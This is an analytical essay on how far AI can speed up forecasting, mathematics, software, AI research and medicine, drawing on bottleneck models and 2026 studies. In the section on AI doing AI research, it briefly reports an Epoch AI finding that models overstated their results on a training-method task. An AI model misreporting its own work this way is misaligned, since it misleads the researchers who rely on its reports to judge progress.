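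One of them is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. In the next Cup, which finished in September, AI systems took the first two places. It was the first time an AI had won, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

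However, Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. The leading bots are also specialised systems that guide a general model through a long research process. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in the spring, a simpler bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of the 54 competitors who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

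Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
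| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best, presumably because the weaker bots lowered the average.

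On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) also found a likely tie, here with people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding, partly because AI that relies on market prices will copy the market's overreactions to news. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, and it calls its own comparisons a small sample.

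Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore narrowly survived so far, since AI has caught up with the best teams without clearly passing them. Both may be near the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case the bots' score would climb quickly and then level off around zero. Alternatively, the bots may be passing the human level on their way up. A few more seasons should help to separate the two explanations.

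AI may already predict company profits better than human analysts do. The journalist Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a start-up's system beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. This is very unlikely to be luck, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts may have reasons to publish estimates that companies can easily exceed.

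AI would change forecasting even if its accuracy improved no further. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. On this account, AI caught up largely by checking more evidence, which makes up for its weaker judgement. It is less clear whether that is enough for harder questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers still have to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often need answers to such questions.

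### Hurricanes and the limits of prediction

Weather shows how hard it is to tell in advance where the limit lies. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring it today grows into a large error in the forecast. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* uses this to argue that prediction has limits no AI can remove. It quotes the scientist behind the "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future seem impossible.

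In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted storm paths more accurately than the main US weather model. The US model simulates the physics of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's learns patterns from records of past weather.

The older model's errors turned out to be reducible. A more accurate forecast of a storm's path helps a town decide whether to evacuate. This success is consistent with the argument about chaos, which allows for better forecasts over a few days and rules out only precise ones over much longer periods. The same could be true of elections and wars, although forecasters have far less data about past wars than about past weather.

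### Gains that do not require greater intelligence

Smith takes the idea of a ceiling seriously, and argues that AI could raise productivity enormously even if its intelligence never far exceeds the human level. The first reason is that AI can be replicated more easily than people. People cannot easily increase the number of human minds, and birth rates are falling, but they can spend part of each year's output on more data centres and robots, so each person would have more and more machines working for them. This is the same advantage as in the chip calculation above, applied to all work instead of only research.

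The second is handling large amounts of data, especially about knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how the company achieves this, because the skill is made up of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith imagines a refinery where sensors and smart glasses record everything the workers do, while AI looks for patterns and suggests small improvements to try. Lagging firms could then catch up with the leaders much sooner.

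This would be a large gain, because acquiring such skills can take decades. But the refinery would still have to try out each suggestion, and some would fail. Smith also notes that a company might have less reason to develop these skills if competitors can quickly reproduce them.

Third, AI might find and use regularities too complex for people to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would explain how people communicate, with frustrating results. Language models now produce fluent text even though nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulent air and perhaps economies could also be too complicated to explain in a textbook but regular enough for a machine to predict or control.

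If that is right, more human researchers would be a poor substitute for AI, because people can only combine their knowledge by explaining it to each other, and some patterns may be too complicated to explain. Language is a strong example but an unusually favourable one, since people had already written an enormous amount of text for models to learn from. There is no comparable record of plasma inside a fusion reactor, so someone would have to build the reactors and run the experiments to collect the data.

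## How much does faster thinking speed up research when other steps stay slow?

A fusion laboratory that gained a million brilliant physicists would still have to wait for its next reactor. How much sooner it would succeed depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much the extra thinking helps. Amodei compares this to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists five factors that might limit progress when thinking is plentiful.

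- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power would let people predict only slightly further ahead.
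- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around some of these limits over time. Researchers might learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or build an instrument to collect data they now lack. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will speed up other sciences less than people might imagine, because by then intelligence will no longer be the main limit.

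Amodei judges whether thinking is the scarce input in a field by looking at how its past discoveries happened. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also make many of the major discoveries in biology, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. This is reasonable evidence that cleverer biologists would have been faster, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because some of those 25 years went into the experiments and genome sequencing that revealed what CRISPR does.

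### A formula for bottlenecks

Amodei's list does not show how large the gain from extra intelligence would be. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to answer that question. It divides research into many tasks, from choosing a question to running a centrifuge. People do some of them and machines do the rest, where "machines" includes telescopes and laboratory equipment as well as AI. If r is the output of each task, then

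rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ).

The number θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. As θ falls, the worst tasks count for more. At θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half, the formula is the harmonic mean, and the harmonic mean of one and infinity is only two. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) used the example of a rocket with a thousand parts but no engine, which will not fly however good the other parts are.

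The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, its output per dollar on those tasks, and θ. In this model, making AI smarter, faster or cheaper matters only because it raises output per dollar.

In the main example, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the share that does not go to labour in statistics for the US and other rich countries. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they do today, research would go only 2.25 times as fast.

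A project whose steps follow one another illustrates why. With θ at −1 and the budget divided as well as possible, the human steps take two-thirds of both the time and the money. If the machines become instant and free, only the human steps take time, so the project shrinks to two-thirds of its original length. The laboratory can also move its machine budget to the human steps, which raises spending on them by half and cuts their time to two-thirds of what it was. The project now takes 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the original time, so it goes 9/4, or 2.25, times as fast.

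If AI also takes over some of the tasks that people do now, the ceiling rises to

(2/3 × share of those tasks left to humans)⁻².

When AI takes over 25% of these tasks, the number in brackets is 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.5⁻² = 4. When it takes over 90%, the number is 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.067, and the ceiling is 225. The table shows how many times faster research would go. It uses Jones's full formula, which also covers machines that are less than infinitely good, and assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

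| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as today's | Machines 100 times as good | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because growth rose roughly 10- to 20-fold with the industrial revolution. For a tenfold speed-up, the number in brackets has to fall to 1/√10, or about 0.316. However intelligent the AI is, this can't happen if people keep more than 47% of their current research tasks, so AI has to take over slightly more than half. The more tasks it takes over, the less capable the machines need to be. They would have to be about 100 times as good as today's if AI took over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times as good if it took over 80%. Amodei's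 "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore miss the tenfold mark if most human research tasks could not be done on a computer.

In the model, making all the machines 1% better speeds up research by about a third of 1%. This marginal return to intelligence matches the machines' share of spending, about a third, and shrinks as the machines improve.

Even 2.25 is a high estimate, because it assumes that microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings also become infinitely productive. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence makes research just 1.44 times as fast. Even so, raising annual productivity growth by that factor, from 1.8% to about 2.6%, would make living standards about 50 times today's after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

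All these figures are for the initial speed-up on a fixed research budget. If the remaining discoveries become harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found in several industries, the later speed-up will be smaller.

### How strong are the bottlenecks in real research?

The −1 figure for θ comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which examined how the success of papers and patents depends on who collaborated on them. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

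Jones also points to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that has the same harmonic form. If a program spends two-thirds of its running time on a part that nobody can speed up, speeding up the rest can make the program at most 1.5 times as fast. Jones's figure of 2.25 is higher because a laboratory can move money to the slow part. The law is exact for steps that run one after another, but many research steps overlap, so it is only a rough guide.

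His third piece of evidence is that statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand now take a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is fairly persuasive, although nobody has a good measure of how fast economics advances.

An estimate from human teams might not apply to AI, partly because the team study is about how far one colleague can make up for another, not how far thinking can make up for a missing experiment. A strong statistician can redo a weak colleague's analysis, but cannot work out how a tumour will respond to a new drug without any relevant data. In this respect, AI could face even tighter bottlenecks than the study suggests.

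However, laboratories chose their current methods when expert thinking was expensive. If it became almost free, they might find ways to use far more of it and run fewer experiments. The ceilings in the model also depend on θ staying the same all the way to infinity, which is hard to check because human researchers differ far less from one another than they would from an AI that was a million times as productive.

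Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated more directly how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power for experiments, the two main inputs to research at leading AI companies. Their baseline model suggests that it can do so easily. A second model, which allows for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, suggests that it can hardly do so at all. With so little data, they could not tell which model is right, and they plan to run randomised trials to get a better answer.

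A value such as −1 is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI. Computing power has grown far more than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, companies should by now be spending almost everything on researchers, because computing power would no longer be the scarce input. But they still spend heavily on both. This may be because the experiments worth running have grown as fast as computing power, as Whitfill and Wu's second model allows.

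Small changes in θ matter a great deal. If θ is −1/2 instead of −1, AI has to take over only about 30% of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a version for AI research in which the equivalent of θ is −0.2. In that version, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

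At θ = 0 there is no ceiling on how much extra thinking can raise research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to combine thinking with physical work and equipment. They give thinking a weight of 0.7, so a hundredfold increase in thinking raises total research effort about 25-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it about 16,000-fold. The 0.7 is labour's share of US research spending. That share reflects how laboratories divide their money at today's prices, and it isn't evidence that the bottlenecks are this weak.

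### Can AI redesign research to avoid a slow step?

Jones's ceilings apply to a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. Suppose a baker develops a new loaf over ten rounds of testing. In each round, the loaf takes a day to rise and bake, and the baker then spends a day thinking about the result, so the work takes 20 days. With instant thinking, it takes 10. If the baker also chooses the tests better, five rounds might be enough. With several more ovens, the baker could try dozens of recipes in each round and might need only two rounds. The work would then take two days, a tenth of the original time, even with the same rising and baking time per loaf.

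Amodei thinks experiments need a minimum amount of time and a minimum number of rounds, but that scientists can run many of them at once and learn more from each round. He guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. This reasoning is sensible, but it overlooks the extra resources needed. Running more experiments at once takes more equipment, more technicians and, for new drugs, more patients, and one of these could become the next bottleneck. It is also hard to know in advance how many rounds are unavoidable.

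To make the loaf in less than a day, the baker would need a different method, such as a simulation that predicts the result without baking. The best-known example in science is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers previously had to work out through laborious experiments. AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize, but Jones doubts that it will make the discovery of cancer drugs anywhere near ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps come after finding a protein's shape. AlphaFold also learned from shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring, so simulation may be much harder in fields that don't yet have such data.

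AI can also change who does each task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology increases the research done per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In Jones's terms, the ceiling would keep rising as AI improved. Letting the human share shrink is more realistic than treating it as fixed, but the model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers will have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

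New tools can also create work for people. Jones notes that computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. AI is likely to create work in checking its output. Even if AI gets 98% of the work on a rocket right, errors in the other 2% can make it explode. If people have to check everything AI produces, checking becomes the slow step. AI that could reliably check its own work would remove much of this problem. Such checking is easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, than in a biology laboratory.

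The gains will therefore vary between fields and between stages of research. Jones expects them to be largest in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller in drug development and particle physics. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where researchers have found few anomalies (results that existing theories cannot explain). They also think AI has helped more with design than with coming up with research questions.

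### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu, an AI expert and an economist, describe a similar limit for the whole economy in their Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching, although both also take a lot of thought. Better teaching materials help a school, for example, but it still needs teachers and classrooms.

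If P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here τ (tau) is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ (rho) corresponds to Jones's θ. When ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, so only the physical part is left and total output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × P. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If ρ is positive, the two sectors can replace each other more easily and output does not level off in this way.

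Kording and Marinescu's main example uses an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67, and a τ of 0.2. If both sectors start at 1, total output starts at 1 and levels off at about 11. The elasticity comes from studies of how capital replaces labour in US manufacturing, and they chose τ to illustrate a case in which wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. Neither number measures how intelligence and physical work combine.

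They also try elasticities from 0.5 to 0.9. With τ still at 0.2, the ceiling is 5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about two million at 0.9. So the gains from more intelligence could have a mathematical limit but almost no limit in practice. Assuming that the sectors are complements implies a ceiling, but its height depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

Kording and Marinescu offer some evidence that intelligence already has diminishing returns. For instance, a famous study of children with very high IQs found that many had only moderately successful careers, while two children whose scores were too low for the study later won Nobel Prizes. This shows that IQ tests are an imperfect guide to achievement, but not that greater ability stops helping. The Olympiad results suggest that it continues to help.

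They also cite small time savings from early chatbots, about 3% in a Danish study and 5% in an American one. But AI now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so these figures are a poor guide to its current effects, let alone its future ones.

The ceiling is also a multiple of P, so it rises whenever the physical sector grows. Kording and Marinescu hold P fixed when they derive the limit, because physical equipment improves much more slowly than AI. Capital used in the US economy grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that AI will bring a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. If they are right, AI would raise the ceiling by helping people build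 more factories, robots and laboratories, but building them would also take time.

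## What has happened in mathematics and software, where thinking is most of the work?

If a shortage of thinking has held back research, plentiful AI should help most in mathematics and software, as Benjamin Jones expects. So far, the results have been spectacular in mathematics and more mixed in software.

### A third of the best-known open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in the main index of mathematical literature. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

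| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

Before this year, mathematicians resolved about 1% of these problems annually, whether the problems were very famous or only fairly well known. Binder estimates that the past six months amount to more than 25 years of normal progress on the top 300.

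The ranking measures attention, which is only a rough guide to importance. It also favours questions precise enough to have a name, so it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as inventing definitions and finding new questions. The pace may not last, because AI companies have been running strong new models on a backlog built up over decades, and the problems that remain will include many that the models have already failed to solve.

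The largest single release shows how common failure is. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

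The failures matter less than they would for a human mathematician, because each attempt is cheap. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result is about $1,000 to $11,000. Binder assumes that a person would need at least as much effort per problem as a paper takes, which is more than four months of full-time work. Many famous problems have taken years. A few AI results cost much more than the typical one. Binder estimates that a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took $2.7 million of computing.

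### Three of the results

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose you are drawing up a guest list under conditions such as "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Carla", where at least one of the three parts must hold. The puzzle is whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With 30 possible guests, the number of lists is about a billion, and it doubles with each extra guest.

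Clever methods avoid checking every list, but the hypothesis was that, in the hardest cases, each extra guest would still multiply the time needed by some fixed factor on average, whatever the method. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for which the average factor shrinks towards 1 as the list of possible guests grows. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many earlier papers had assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work. The new methods may still be very slow, and the more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.

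Another result concerns multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which computers do constantly in graphics, engineering and AI. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, so doubling their width means eight times as much work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). For very large grids, doubling the width then means about 4.8 times as much work. The proof also rules out any method with a lower exponent.

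The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of x. OpenAI's October release included a weaker bound of roughly x^(7/8). There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The October bound allows the estimate to be wrong by about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

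Even the weaker bound amazed mathematicians. Tim Santens had thought of it as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with help from the company's internal models.

### What use have the results had?

Most known uses so far are in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the bound on primes.

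The October release had little reported effect outside mathematics in its first days. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical implications. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the bound on primes as "none". The bound removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast. The matrix result may also have little practical value, because earlier record-setting methods were too cumbersome to save time on matrices of any practical size.

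Aaronson still expects some of the new ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, or once AI can apply them without that understanding. Number theory, too, had few practical uses until the 1970s, when it became the basis of public key cryptography, which now protects online payments. The new mathematics may also do harm in cryptography. In *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, Roberts (2026) quotes a Johns Hopkins security expert who warned, "We might lose public key cryptography."

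### Software: more code, but not many more products

Software is a better test of usefulness because researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits. They then submit a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes before adding them to the main version. A release is a version packaged for users.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records from 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

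AI may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that using AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so gains at most firms would probably be smaller.

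The extra code created a queue for review. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also wrote comments less often.

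Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence of quality, because some faults take a long time to appear. He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra code achieved.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

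| What they measured | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, because AI speeds up writing code but people still have to review it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which is a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 in Jones's main example. If people kept all their current tasks, infinitely good machines would make research only 1.7 times as fast in Jones's formula with 0.25, compared with 2.25 times as fast with 0.5.

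That estimate depends on the assumption that weak links cause the gap, which may have other causes. AI may write longer code to do the same job, and each release may now contain more improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had grown, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any marketplace. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

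Perhaps many of the additional apps are poor, or good ones take time to become known. Total use is also an imperfect measure of value, because a better app can replace a worse one without anyone spending more time on their phone. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the overall argument, because software has almost no physical steps and is still limited by the time people need to check, choose and learn to use what AI produces.

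Some of these bottlenecks can ease. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its reviewing within a year, and releases rose by 10% with autocomplete alone but by 30% with all three generations of tools. Research on AI and programming also becomes outdated quickly. METR found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower in early 2025. It began another experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up.

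### Can AI do AI research?

AI research combines programming, experiments and judgement about what to try. Of these, METR measures programming best. Its "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

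A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace someone for three working days. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, it would succeed about 3% of the time. People or other AI systems therefore have to notice failures and try again, which is much easier when a test can detect them.

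The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

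Two other studies suggest a similar weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

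AI can speed up research without having the best ideas, because much of the work is engineering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### Was thinking scarce, or are the answers easy to check?

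The simplest explanation for the results in mathematics is that thinking was the scarce input, so progress sped up once AI could supply more of it. Another is that mathematics and programming suit AI because computers can check many of the answers. The program Lean, for example, can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the original question, but this can be quick when the statement is short, as with the October bound on primes, which takes only nine lines to state.

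Automatic checking helps during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says this method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Checking also helps after training, because it makes failed attempts easy to discard. OpenAI could attempt 4,000 problems and fail on more than 90% of them, which few laboratories could do if every attempt needed a physical experiment.

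But easy checking doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Binder found that explicit counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, made up about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If AI were mainly guessing and testing, one might expect counterexamples to make up a larger share of its results than of human ones.

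Some of the proofs also make surprising connections. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Humans devised the trick, but using it on such different problems looks more like insight than trial and error.

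Epoch AI's test also complicates the checking explanation. A new training method is fairly easy to score by training a model with it and measuring the improvement, yet the AI systems did badly, perhaps because each check required an expensive experiment and they could not make thousands of attempts. If so, the cost of checking may matter as much as whether a clear test exists.

The two explanations are compatible because they bear on different premises. The results in mathematics are strong evidence for premise 1, at least in that field, because it is hard to think of anything besides AI that changed enough in six months to make progress around 50 times as fast. Easy checking matters more for premise 2, since it gives a reason to doubt that AI will soon think as well about questions whose answers take years to confirm.

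The evidence for premise 3 is weaker than the number of solved problems suggests. A theorem that nobody has yet understood or used is like a code change that hasn't been released to users. Nobody has measured how much faster people are putting new mathematics to use, but if software is a guide, the increase will be far smaller than 50-fold.

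## How far could AI speed up medicine?

New drugs have to be tested in patients, which takes much longer than checking a proof by computer. Even so, Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

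He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. One reason is that successful projects often started small, which suggests that ideas were scarcer than money. Another is that most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

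Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei answers that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring the results. This answers the objection about data quality well, although each experiment would still take time. The evidence from small projects is weaker, because people remember the few that succeeded and forget the rest.

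Some of Amodei's predictions also go further than a century of ordinary progress would. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Another 100 years at that rate would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would require different methods.

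### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Human trials then have three phases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which draws on information from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients.

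The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the table's estimates for each stage in 2010, and costs have risen since then.

| Stage | Years | Cost per attempt | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a compound | 4.5 | $14 million | 51% |
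| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% |

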